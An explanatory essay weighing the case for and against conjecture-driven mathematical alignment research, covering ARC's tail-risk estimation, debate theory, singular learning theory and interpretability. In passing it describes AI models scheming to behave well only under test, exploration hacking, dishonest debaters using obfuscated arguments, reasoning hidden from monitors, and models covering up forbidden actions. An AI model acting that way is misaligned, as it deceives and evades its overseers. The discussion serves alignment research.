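# Objections to conjecture-driven theory as a way to align real AI systems

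## How alignment theory built on conjectures is meant to work

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. The systems discussed here are neural networks, mathematical functions that turn an input, such as a typed request, into an output, such as an answer or an action. What a network does depends on its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs as it computes. A large language model has billions of them. An algorithm sets the weights during training by running the network on many examples, scoring each output, and slightly adjusting every weight in the direction that would have improved the score. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that the examples determine a network's behaviour only on similar inputs. Many other networks would have fitted the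 same data but behaved differently on other inputs.

Most alignment researchers work by experiment. They train models, test them, and change the training when the tests reveal bad behaviour. A smaller group works from mathematics, and alignment researchers disagree about whether that approach can make real systems safer.

A conjecture is a precise claim that someone has proposed without a proof. It becomes a theorem once someone proves it. If the claim covers infinitely many cases, one counterexample refutes it, but no number of confirming examples can prove it. Conjecture-driven theory means stating a conjecture because its truth or falsehood would matter for alignment, then trying to prove or refute it.

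The worry is mostly about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. They are too large and irregular to prove much about directly, so theorists usually start with toy models, systems simple enough to analyse fully. A small, untrained network with random weights is a common choice.

Much of the theory depends on the difference between sampling and heuristic argument, two ways of estimating a quantity without calculating it exactly. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates the difference by asking what share of the whole numbers up to 2^30, roughly a billion, have an even number of prime factors. To estimate this by sampling, one could pick a thousand of the numbers at random, factor each one and count how many qualify. For an AI model, sampling means running the model on randomly chosen inputs and watching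 what happens. A heuristic argument makes a mathematical claim plausible without proving it. In the whole-number example, one could reason that even has no obvious advantage over odd, presume that each number is equally likely to fall either way, independently of the others, and answer "about half" without factoring anything. This can go badly wrong if the numbers have some structure that the presumption ignores. Sampling carries a different risk, since it assumes that the unchecked cases resemble the checked ones.

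### The route from a worry to a safer model

Conjecture-driven theory is supposed to reach real systems through five links:

1. An informal worry about what an AI system might do.
2. A formal statement, a claim in mathematics that stands for the worry or for a way of removing it, exact enough that a proof or a counterexample would settle it.
3. A proof or a refutation of that statement.
4. A method built on the result, such as a training procedure or a monitor.
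5. Use of the method on a frontier model.

ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) considers a hypothetical company with an AI engineering assistant that reads a project description and suggests what to do. The assistant is nearly always useful, but it must never suggest something that would cause large-scale harm, such as a doomsday device. The company has testers look for requests that lead it to make such a suggestion, and retrains it on whatever they find. The testers may still miss the danger, either because such requests are so rare that they never try one, or because the assistant has aims of its own and behaves well whenever it suspects a test.

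*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) notes that when people query a model billions of times a day, even rare worst-case behaviour will occur. A failure that happens once in a billion requests would then occur daily in use, but testers who tried a million random requests would have only about a one in a thousand chance of seeing it.

To state the worry formally, let x be a request picked at random from a specified range, M(x) the assistant's suggestion, and C a detector that outputs 1 if a suggestion is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The quantity of interest is P(C(M(x)) = 1), the probability that a random request ends in catastrophe. ARC argues that this covers the scheming assistant too. However good the assistant is at spotting tests, it will probably misjudge sometimes, so its probability of catastrophe should be higher than that of an assistant with no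 such aims, even if both are tiny.

Sampling is impractical for probabilities this small, but theorists hope to do better by using knowledge of the network's internals. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a deliberately simple example. Suppose the detector C fires only when three conditions hold at once, each holds for one request in a million, and an analysis of the network shows that they are independent. The probability of catastrophe is then the product of the three probabilities, or 10^-18. Estimating it by sampling alone would take about 10^18 runs of the model. Someone who knows the structure could measure each condition separately, which would take only about three million runs.

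Real networks will have structure far messier than three independent conditions, and ARC does not expect people to be able to read a full description of it. This description, an advice string that ARC writes as π, might be as long as the network itself. An algorithm would use it to produce a mechanistic estimate, which is deduced from the weights without assuming that unseen inputs resemble seen ones.

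ARC wants to prove that for every kind of network there is an estimator which, given the right advice string, does at least as well as sampling in the same running time. ARC calls this claim the matching sampling principle and regards it as semi-formal. It descends from the no-coincidence principle, the older idea that any surprising behaviour in a computation has some structural reason. If someone found a kind of network with no such estimator, ARC would have to weaken the claim or drop it.

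The method would then run alongside training. Software would track structure as it forms in the weights, turn it into an advice string, and feed that to the estimator. The estimator would return a probability of catastrophe without anyone needing to have seen the model fail, and training would continue until that probability was acceptably small.

To apply its approach to a frontier model, ARC needs both the estimator and a detector C that a model more capable than the detector cannot fool. It also needs a way to handle the requests that real users send. The pattern of those requests, such as how often people ask for homework help, depends on the users, so nobody can deduce it from the model's weights. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who founded ARC and returned to lead it, gives about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI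 arrives.

Resolution, a non-profit that started work in 2026, aims for asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training method becomes acceptably safe once quantities such as data and training time are large enough. It plans to prove these under stated assumptions about training, rather than for neural networks as such, and then to bring actual practice as close to those assumptions as possible, accepting that they may never hold exactly.

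### The main programmes

ARC is trying to predict a neural network's behaviour from its weights, using heuristic arguments. Christiano says the plan depends on two bets, that everything a computation does has a good explanation and that finding the explanation for a trained network is tractable. Other theorists apply complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require, to AI debate. In debate, AI systems argue against each other so that a weaker judge can assess answers it could not have checked alone. The theorists try to establish when honesty is the debaters' best strategy and whether training will lead them to it. Researchers in singular learning theory study how a network changes during training, using measures such as the local learning coefficient, which gauges the complexity of the solution the network has reached. They hope to learn when to intervene in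 training, and on what, to influence the resulting model. Agent foundations researchers look for new theory about minds in general, including how a superintelligent system would behave after it has learned a great deal, modified itself and dealt with other agents. Gillen, in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* (2026), places the work in the tradition of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and lists concepts, trust and the basis of game theory among its current subjects.

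Resolution now works on the last three. Its founders came from the AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that brought singular learning theory to alignment. Funding on this scale is new to the field. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and on the need for computing power.

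### What a prize buys

Once a question is stated formally, whoever posed it can offer a prize for an answer and say in advance what will count as one. Mathematicians have long done this. Paul Erdős, the Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of problems, offered prizes for many of them, from a token $10 to thousands of dollars for those he thought important or hard, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

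ARC's *Prizes for matrix completion problems* (2023) shows how the terms work in alignment. ARC offered $5,000 for a solution to either of two questions. In one, a few entries of a large square table of numbers are known, including its diagonal. The question is whether a fast algorithm can tell if the missing entries can be filled in to make the whole table positive semidefinite, a property that every table of variances and covariances has. ARC would pay the same for such an algorithm or for a proof that the problem is hard, given any hardness assumption already in the literature. The offer stood for three months, and ARC also offered smaller amounts for partial progress or for anything that helped it realise it should give up.

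Although the question doesn't involve AI, ARC asked it because it was one of the simplest cases for which ARC lacked a fast heuristic estimator, and ARC could not tell whether it was overlooking something easy. Nobody solved either problem. ARC gave three awards of $500 each and concluded that it had probably not missed a simple solution, according to its *Matrix completion prize results* (2023). This was some evidence that its original goal was too strong, and ARC then expected to relax what it required of an estimator.

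Other people pose conjectures because they want a tool for their own later work. Wentworth and Lorell's *$500 Bounty Problem* (2025) concerns "natural latents", hidden variables that account for what two sets of observations have in common. For example, if a loaded die produces two records of 500 rolls each, the die's bias explains everything the records share, and either record alone gives a fair estimate of it. The looser of Wentworth and Lorell's two definitions allows the variable to carry extra randomness, while the stricter one requires that either set of observations nearly determine it. They conjectured that whenever a variable meets the looser definition to within some error, another meets the stricter one to within roughly the same error, and they said that two or three times the error would be acceptable. The strict kind is easier to work with, so a proof would have let them use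 it without losing generality. A counterexample might have earned part of the $500, depending on how thoroughly it ruled out similar results.

Some prizes are meant to gather ideas or recruit people. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for strategies to make a model report its latent knowledge. It did not require a theorem, partly because ARC thought that working on the problem was a good way to learn how ARC thinks. ALTER, another alignment research group, ran a theory prize in 2023 whose winners could receive a job offer as well as money.

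A prize can also pay for measured progress on a toy model. In 2026 ARC opened its White-Box Estimation Challenge, with at least $100,000 in prizes. Contestants receive the weights of a random network and must estimate its average output as accurately as they can within a computing budget. The first networks have eight hidden layers of 256 units each. ARC is betting that methods for random networks can be adapted, one training step at a time, to trained ones. Accuracy is easy to score, but an entry could win with finely tuned code from which ARC learns nothing. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* therefore set aside $10,000 in one phase and $20,000 in the next for the method that ARC judges has most improved its understanding.

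### Where the objections fall

Sceptics of conjecture-driven theory have four main complaints about the route from an informal worry to a method for aligning frontier models. The first is that the worry loses its meaning when it is turned into a formal statement, so proving a theorem about that statement teaches us little about real neural networks. Sceptics also doubt that enough people have the skill to pose good formal statements and to prove or refute them. Their third complaint is that a hard conjecture can stay open for decades, and powerful AI may arrive before it is settled. Finally, they argue that a theorem about a simplified system may not lead to a practical method, or that the method may not work on frontier models.

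## The case for stating precise conjectures

Defenders of conjecture-driven theory give five main reasons for it, and someone can accept some of them while rejecting others. For example, someone could doubt that a theorem will ever establish that a frontier model is safe, and still think that a precise statement is the best way to settle an argument or to get help from a mathematician who has never thought about AI.

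### Settling disagreements

Researchers disagree about the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) belief that everything a neural network does has an explanation, and ARC found it hard to argue with those who doubt it because the belief was so informal. In *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), ARC's Eric Neyman tried to give both sides a definite claim to debate.

Neyman starts from the no-coincidence principle, which the mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed. It implies that if 11% of the digits of pi were 3s, instead of the expected 10%, there should be an explanation. To make the principle formal, ARC needed objects for which it could calculate how unlikely a coincidence was. It chose reversible circuits, which turn one string of 3n bits into another without losing any information. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

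When n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled them at random, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ended in ten zeros, so about a thousand should. The chance that none does is roughly e^-1024. Yet some circuits never produce such an output from these inputs. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

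ARC conjectures that there is always a reason of some kind and that it fits in a fairly short advice string. More exactly, it conjectures that a fast checking algorithm exists that takes a circuit and an advice string and either accepts or rejects. For every circuit with the property, some short advice string makes the algorithm accept, but for 99% of random circuits, no advice string does. "Fast" and "short" mean that the running time and the length grow only polynomially with the size of the circuit.

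ARC's abandoned drafts are good evidence for the value of precision, because nobody could have found their faults in a vague claim such as "everything a network does has an explanation". ARC first considered circuits that output 1 on every input. But many random circuits give the same output whatever the input, so this is no great coincidence, and a checker could succeed by trying a few inputs and ignoring the advice. ARC then tried circuits that never output a string of zeros. This ruled out that shortcut but did not solve the problem of random circuits' odd behaviour, so ARC switched to reversible circuits.

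ARC would like to know if the conjecture is false, because it might then lose faith that neural networks are explainable and turn to other research. This is believable, given that ARC expected to relax its goals after nobody solved its matrix completion problems. But a refutation should change ARC's mind only if the conjecture fails for a reason related to explanations. Neyman admits that it could be false for an unrelated reason, and thinks it more likely that it is true for an unsatisfying reason.

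Someone also has to be able to settle the conjecture, and both proving and disproving it may be difficult. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, although researchers might still find a checker that seems to work. Changing 99% to 100% would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, the claim that whenever "yes" answers to a type of question have short, checkable proofs, "no" answers have them too. Most complexity theorists doubt that claim. But disproving ARC's weaker version outright would also disprove NP = coNP, so a realistic refutation would probably rely on an unproved assumption about which problems are hard.

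ARC's newer claims are easier to test. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano imagines giving GPT-5.6 simple, random mathematics problems. Today we can only find its success rate by running it and counting the correct answers. ARC is betting that the rate could instead be predicted by analysing how the model works. Christiano thinks it very likely that explanations good enough to do this exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them is tractable. If ARC is going to fail, he sees a significant probability that it will find out within 6 to 12 months. We can then fairly test the claim that precise statements settle disagreements by seeing whether ARC and its critics change their minds.

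### Results that other people can use

A lemma is a proved result used as a step towards something else. It stays true whatever its author's purpose, so a researcher who thinks ARC's plan is hopeless can still use ARC's lemmas. Informal arguments about AI usually depend more on the author's assumptions about future systems, so a reader with different assumptions has to work out which parts still hold.

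The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built its research agenda around debate. A commenter who did not expect debate to work was still glad that the agenda led to subproblems that would be useful under other approaches. AISI also lists two of ARC's problems, including the no-coincidence conjecture, among those it wants solved, although ARC does not work on debate. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025) hopes that the same subproblems would still be important if debate were replaced with another way of supervising AI.

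So far this is evidence that researchers with different plans can share questions, but for the work to be cumulative they must be able to share answers too. That requires definitions that suit more than one purpose, since a theorem about one kind of debate may be useless to someone who needs a slightly different kind. A good test would be to look for later proofs or training methods that would fail if an earlier alignment theorem were false, especially ones by researchers who reject the plan behind it. Counting citations would not be enough, because people often cite work they do not build on.

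### Confidence before training

Resolution, which launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent, thinks most AI companies' alignment methods are "essentially reactive". Changing the training whenever tests reveal bad behaviour can work well, but the company doing it has no idea when it will stop working. Resolution wants reasons for confidence before anyone trains a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, because it may be impossible to fix the system afterwards.

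Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, told 80,000 Hours that his colleagues at DeepMind had trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without saying racist things. When they trained it to write poetry as well, it still avoided racism in its factual answers but readily wrote racist poems. Irving expects a similar risk when AI passes human level, because companies have no data from systems beyond that level. According to Irving, Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, took the other side when they both worked at OpenAI, arguing that a model trained on good behaviour would keep behaving well as it grew. Irving accepts that more capable models tend to generalise better, but he doesn't think anyone should rely on it.

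Irving describes three ways to study a system that does not exist yet. Researchers can experiment on the best current models, design small experiments that reproduce one particular obstacle, or write down a mathematical model of the future system. A mathematical model could help with debate, for example. Current AI debaters lose accuracy after a few turns, so nobody can observe what happens when superhuman debaters argue for hundreds of turns, but a theorist can assume debaters with certain abilities and ask whether honesty is the winning strategy. Irving says nobody can yet prove, even in a toy setting, that methods like debate would work for a superintelligence.

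Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, compares AI with early steam engines, which engineers improved by tinkering, with little idea of why they worked. In 1817 a boiler exploded on a steam packet at Norwich and killed ten people, and a parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests. Decades later, thermodynamics and related theories gave engineers a deeper understanding of heat and of when materials suddenly fail. This history only partly supports Hoogland's argument, because the practical rules came long before the theory. It is a reason to develop theory in advance only if the first bad AI accident could be too serious to learn from.

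UK AISI thinks that experiments on current models may be too weak a basis for trusting stronger ones, and that proving a whole model safe may be too hard. It would rather prove that honesty is the winning strategy once debate training has converged, and use experiments to check that it has converged. Such a proof would usually still allow a small rate of error. Learning theory normally treats these errors as random, but an advanced model might be able to choose when to make them.

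This kind of confidence therefore depends on theorists having modelled the right features of a system they have never seen. The most persuasive evidence would be for theorists to predict that one training method will fail and another will succeed, and for the prediction to hold in later models stronger than any available when they made it. Irving hopes Resolution can give companies roughly this: a proof that one method works where another fails, and a small experiment with the same result, which the companies could then try to repeat at scale.

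In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano also argues for starting now. He sees a 20–30% chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He expects that efforts to buy time would then gain months or years, not decades, and that people would spend much of that time on emergencies. AI might help, but its conceptual work could still be poor, so he would like some of the thinking done beforehand. This makes sense only if today's researchers can guess what the later systems will be like. As evidence that they can, Christiano cites his own 2016 description of transformative AI, which he considers a good description of 2026.

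### Problems for people outside alignment

UK AISI would prefer to give complexity theorists who want to help with alignment a well-defined problem, because they could otherwise spend months learning the field's concerns. Its team starts from a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and breaks the main claim into smaller ones until it reaches gaps that specialists could fill. For debate, for example, specialists could try to show that honest answers win, or that a model cannot undermine its own training through exploration hacking, which means avoiding behaviour that the training would reinforce.

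In prover-estimator debate, one AI breaks a claim into parts and another estimates how likely each part is to be true. The known bound on how complex the estimator must be grows with several quantities, including the depth of the debate and the number of parts at each step. UK AISI asks whether anyone can remove one of those factors or show that the bound is already as good as possible. A specialist could answer this question without an opinion about superintelligence.

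Most of UK AISI's theoretical questions are separate enough to work on in parallel. When it published the agenda, UK AISI thought the existing problems alone could occupy ten times as many theorists as were then working on alignment. ARC also tries to attract theorists. Neyman's article pitches the no-coincidence conjecture to theoretical computer scientists, who might care about it as a natural weakening of NP = coNP even if they have no interest in neural networks.

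Dividing the work like this is useful only if the specialists' answers combine into a complete safety case. If the safety case leaves out a necessary claim, specialists could answer every question correctly and the system could still be unsafe. A specialist who does not know the purpose of a question is also unlikely to notice that it is the wrong question. The alignment team can judge how well it divided the work by whether it can use an outsider's solution directly in its safety case. If it keeps having to restate the problem after seeing the solution, the outsiders needed to know more about alignment than the team had supposed.

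### Checking research done by AI

Resolution plans to have AI systems do much of its research. These systems can already run experiments and prove new mathematical results, but they also make mistakes, some of which are very hard to catch. Resolution therefore wants to use both mathematics and experiments to guard against false progress. Its researchers would use theory to explain what they have observed, derive a prediction, and test it with another experiment.

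Resolution even says that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". Proofs appeal partly because a computer can check them. Irving told 80,000 Hours that models are better at tasks with such a clear test of success, so theory may be easier to automate than experimental work. He thinks AI companies do hardly any alignment theory because their experience has taught them that experiments work.

Irving still wants the experiments, partly because they can reveal problems that theorists have missed. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes ran debates in which people argued about the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who had not seen the problems. Barnes found and fixed several ways for a dishonest debater to win, but could not fix another. The dishonest debater would give a false argument so complicated that neither side could find the flaw. If the honest debater insisted that there was one, the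 dishonest debater could ask where it was. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it is easy to describe mathematically. Irving knows of no good solution and expects that the problem could affect any method in which AI systems help to supervise themselves.

Researchers can also check different kinds of theory against each other. A proof that honest debate is stable is no use if training never leads to honest debate, and Resolution expresses the hope that learning theorists can determine whether it will. Debate researchers could then identify which behaviour to reward at the points where learning theorists recommend intervening.

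Proofs filter out false progress only if it shows up as an invalid proof or a failed prediction, so a valid proof of an irrelevant statement would pass. Resolution accepts that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics and that current models lack the judgement of the best human researchers. Because its proofs will concern toy settings, it expects that further experiments could always add confidence. It is also unsure whether automated research will succeed in time.

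Researchers could test whether theory filters out wrong conclusions by giving AI agents research questions whose answers are known but hidden from the agents. One group would run only experiments, and the other would run experiments and write proofs, with the same budget for each group. If theory is a good filter, the second group should end up with fewer wrong conclusions.

### Defences that ask for less

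Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, made a more modest case in reply to David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher who had become very sceptical of its plan. Hilton wants a formal framework for heuristic arguments that is good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. He thinks this would probably be useful for something, just as a complete account of a network's internal workings would be. His case does not rest on the full plan, or mainly on the hope that ARC will find something useful along the way. For him, estimating the probability of catastrophe is a way to try out the framework, and ARC could change the application later.

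Matolcsi answered that the framework would still have to deal with empirical regularities, facts about the world that a model learns from data and that nobody can deduce from its weights alone. For example, "Obama" usually follows "Barack". After further thought, Hilton agreed that no realistic use in alignment could avoid these regularities, though he expected them to be easier to handle once a framework existed. His defence therefore relaxes the demands on the framework less than it first appears to. It would be much better supported if people outside ARC used such a framework to learn something about a model trained on real data that they could not learn more easily by running it.

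David Manheim defends mathematical AI safety as work to pursue alongside other approaches. In 2023, when many people in the field had turned to language models, he argued that theorists had already identified several of the problems experimenters were studying. He also thought practical methods might keep early human-level systems under control for a decade or two, giving theorists time to work, but fail on much stronger systems. He pointed out that every approach is less likely to succeed if powerful AI arrives sooner.

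Manheim's claim about resources is easier to check. He argued that funding mathematics would take little away from other safety work, because that work was no longer badly short of money and because people suited to mathematics were often less suited to machine learning. Funders could look at what mathematicians do when they don't get grants for theory. If most of them do useful experimental work instead, then funding theory takes more away from other safety work than Manheim assumed.

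Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal in 2026, has argued to a wider public that mathematics is critical to understanding the foundations of AI in a "precise, reproducible, and rigorous way" (Tsimerman 2026, *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*). This is an argument for mathematics in general, and a mathematician could accept it without wanting to start from conjectures. It also assumes that neural networks have foundations regular enough for a theory to capture. Tsimerman is joining OpenAI because he thinks a machine learning lab is the best place to work on AI safety (Nichols 2026, *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*). If mathematicians there can predict how a model will behave when the engineers who trained it cannot, and another team can reproduce the prediction, that would be strong evidence for Tsimerman's view of mathematics.

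## The case against relying on them

Sceptics of conjecture-driven theory disagree about what alignment researchers should do instead. Some want almost all the work to be experimental. Others are theorists who like much of the mathematics but want to see it work on small systems before anyone makes larger claims for it. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, thinks ARC's plan will fail but credits ARC for having one.

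### Treating alignment as an experimental science

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, later a researcher at OpenAI, complained that hardly anyone was working on the hardest part of alignment in a way that might succeed within five years. He meant supervising AI more capable than its supervisors. Companies were training models on people's ratings of their answers, and he expected this to stop working once people could no longer judge the answers. For example, an AI that helps run a business might propose a plan so complicated that nobody could tell whether it broke the law.

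Aschenbrenner respected Christiano but described his research at ARC as "trying to solve alignment via galaxy-brain math proofs". He argued that nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, often guided by crude tricks and intuition, while sophisticated theory had contributed little. He expected the same to be true of alignment. He was also very sceptical that abstract work on decision theory, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's, would help, because it had so little connection to actual machine learning.

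He still wanted people to think ahead, by working out which methods might function on superhuman AI and then testing those methods on current models. One project he admired tried to detect whether a model was being honest without using human judgements of its answers, so the method could in principle keep working after human judgement had failed. Treating alignment as a machine learning problem would also let the field, which then had only about 300 people, recruit from what he estimated were at least 100,000 machine learning researchers.

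A commenter replied that making AI more capable and making it safe are different kinds of task. Someone trying to make a model more capable needs to find only one change that works. They can try many, see the results immediately and easily discard the failures, and a better score is roughly what they want. Making a model safe requires finding every way it could go wrong, and no score can guarantee that this has been done. Experimental results may not apply to models built on different principles, and if the first really dangerous model fails, there may not be another chance. The commenter concluded that alignment needs more proofs, not fewer, but admitted that this might be a rationalisation of an existing belief.

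The commenter is right that a failed alignment method may do more harm than a failed capability experiment. But proofs would not necessarily be more reliable, since their assumptions about a future system could fail at the same moment as the experiments. Aschenbrenner had already accepted part of the point. He thought improving current methods step by step was the most plausible plan available, but that it might well fail and should be the backup.

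Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since moved closer to his position. Its interpretability team looks inside networks to study how they arrive at their outputs. For years the team's main aim was to understand networks fully, by splitting them into parts that people can interpret and describing how those parts interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable.

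The change also responds to urgent problems. Developers often check on a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the models at the time.

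*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one of the newer tools. The tool starts as two copies of a language model. One copy turns a snapshot of the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, into a written description, and the other tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate recovery, so the description has to carry information about what the model was computing. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used the tool to find cases where the model's internal activity reflected a belief that it was being tested, but its output did not mention this.

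Empiricists point out that this did not require a theorem. But the training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers had to confirm their findings by other methods. Lindsey's team does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

Anthropic was never testing conjecture-driven theory, so its change of priorities is only indirect evidence about ARC. It is still relevant because Christiano considers the most ambitious interpretability research quite similar to ARC's agenda and thinks people should assess the two in the same way, though he expects ARC's approach to be significantly more likely to succeed. The difficulty of a complete account is the part that should worry ARC, because the urgent problems would have been a good reason to change course even if a complete account were only a few years away. Google DeepMind's interpretability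 team had made a similar move a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues report that they gave up ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on problems that matter for safety, using experiments to measure their progress.

Some interpretability researchers think their colleagues gave up too soon on reading networks directly. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, re-examines the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron, which had persuaded much of the field that direct reading was impossible. In the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network, almost no neurons made sense. With ordinary improvements to the network's design, and no change in its size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire,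 presents this as a working hypothesis and reports that most neurons in much larger models now make sense too. That would help anyone trying to explain networks, but it would not be enough for ARC. As ARC warns, a model's deception would lie in how its neurons interact, so someone could understand every neuron separately and still miss it.

Christiano supplies one of the best arguments for putting experiments first. In *Returning to ARC*, he says existing methods could probably keep working, in principle, until AI is broadly superhuman, but he thinks it fairly likely that AI would take over anyway because developers had applied them badly. He calls this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC. Someone who joins ARC is preparing for the less likely case, in which existing methods fail even if applied well, when they could be helping developers apply those methods well.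 Christiano answers that both kinds of work should continue, but he now thinks the large majority of alignment research should build scientific understanding, with a little effort left for the most promising new methods. An empiricist could accept that division and still dispute whether ARC's method is among the most promising.

### Theory in smaller steps

Dmitry Vaintrob came to the subject from mathematics and shares ARC's taste for rigour. He criticised ARC's plan in two long comments on Hilton's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024), which sets out the plan as a diagram. The diagram has heuristic explanations (accounts of a network's behaviour built from heuristic arguments) at its root, and everything ARC hopes to do with them depends on that root. Vaintrob thought heuristic explanations were worth studying but saw no strong evidence that they belonged at the root.

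He compared the diagram to the ideas of Stephen Wolfram, who believes that cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules, can lead to a theory of all physics. Wolfram could draw a diagram with cellular automata at the root and the rest of science above them. But cellular automata might be interesting, and even useful to physicists, without being the foundation of physics.

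Vaintrob understands heuristic arguments as a way to decide which parts of a system to treat as noise, or as independent of one another. He wanted to see ARC do this for something in a real network. For example, some image networks can recognise or draw a cat's fur, which has a partly random texture. ARC had no guess about which parts of such a network to treat as independent in order to explain how it does this, and Vaintrob thought a healthy field would have at least a few ideas this specific. He suspected that networks work because of particular features of the world and of learning, such as approximate symmetries, or patterns at one scale that barely affect those at another. A general theory of independence might miss these features.

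Hilton said Vaintrob had written probably the best critique of ARC's agenda since ARC began its work on heuristic explanations, and he did not claim to have fully rebutted it. He distinguished four versions of ARC's belief, from the loosest to the most specific, and was comfortable defending the loosest, which favours a mathematical approach over informal stories about what a network is doing. He thought the most specific version was probably too specific and that ARC had spent too long on it. Vaintrob had therefore found a real fault, since ARC had committed itself to details before it had good evidence for them.

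Hilton also complained that researchers pursuing the alternative, interpretability, had rarely beaten simple baseline methods at practical tasks. Vaintrob thought this was the wrong standard, because it would have denied Darwin any credit until breeders used the theory of evolution to improve crops. He would rather judge researchers by whether they have made principled, falsifiable predictions about networks. His view differs from that of the interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which now choose much of their work for its practical use. ARC could also meet his standard long before it has anything to offer an AI company.

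Vaintrob draws his positive advice from the history of physics. Physicists noticed that some very different materials behave alike in certain respects. Lev Landau and others identified a large class of such systems, and their work led to some of the deepest mathematics in modern physics. Vaintrob doubts that they would have succeeded by analysing every conceivable magnet-like system in the abstract. If a piece of mathematics isn't working, he thinks the theorist has most likely chosen the wrong setting for it and should work outwards again from simple examples.

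Some theorists avoid real networks because they worry that what is true of today's networks may not be true of later ones, perhaps because training will reward models that evade detection. They therefore try to assume nothing. Vaintrob replied that this worry applies mainly to exact assumptions, such as that some quantity equals zero, which the slightest change can break. Many of the best assumptions in physics survive small changes. For example, if a quantity is a half, the assumption that it is less than one still holds when the quantity changes slightly. A large enough change can still break such an assumption, but people would notice. So a theory can be robust without being free of assumptions. This is a good answer in principle, but Vaintrob's worked examples are from physics, and somebody still has to find such an assumption that holds for neural networks.

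Vaintrob did not insist that everyone work his way. He pointed out that Andrew Wiles and Grigori Perelman worked directly on enormous problems when they proved Fermat's Last Theorem and the Poincaré conjecture. His one confident recommendation was that ARC keep requiring its ideas to produce interesting results about toy systems.

ARC has since partly met this requirement, with an algorithm that on average beats sampling at estimating the output of simple random networks. But trained networks have structure that random ones lack, and here ARC admits that it does not fully understand any non-trivial example. Its researcher thinks good toy examples would be a huge win and continued failure would be "a huge red flag", which makes the search for them a clear test of Vaintrob's objection.

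### Whether elegant theories usually turn out to be useful

Vaintrob's request is harder to make of agent foundations researchers, who may not study neural networks at all. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes the work as reading mathematics books, thinking hard, and trying to state and prove theorems. Altair finds it hard even to imagine a relevant experiment, because the powerful agents in question do not exist, building one to study would be far too dangerous, and current models do not display the phenomenon Altair wants to understand. In Altair's view, people already have plenty of information about agents but do not understand it.

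Altair compares this to the theory of computation. Alan Turing was trying to understand what computing is, and Altair doubts that experiments could have resolved any of the difficulties in Turing's 1936 paper. People later designed general-purpose programming languages before they had machines to run them on, and worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone had built a quantum computer. Once they had the right definition of computation, they could make progress without checking each step against the physical world.

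A commenter who described themselves as an outsider to AI safety thought the comparison with computation assumed what Altair needed to show. Computation turned out to have a simple, natural definition, but many other ideas that seem clear to us have never had one, and agency could be among them. The commenter also saw a selection effect, because we hear about the abstract mathematics that later proved useful but not about the much larger amount that didn't. For every elegant theory that describes the world, countless equally elegant ones don't. The commenter also thought Altair had plenty to experiment on, since humans and current AI models both behave like agents in some ways but not in others, and a theory of agency ought to identify which.

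Another commenter defended Altair's approach by listing ideas that began with reasoning from first principles, including Einstein's analysis of simultaneity, Turing machines, and Schrödinger's prediction that genes would be stored in an irregular crystal. This commenter argued that most experiments also produce nothing useful, and that a low success rate does not discredit the approach when a few successes account for so much of scientific progress. The first commenter replied that scientists kept those ideas because they tested them and threw out the rivals that failed. Someone who cannot think of a relevant experiment cannot discover that their theory is wrong for the problem.

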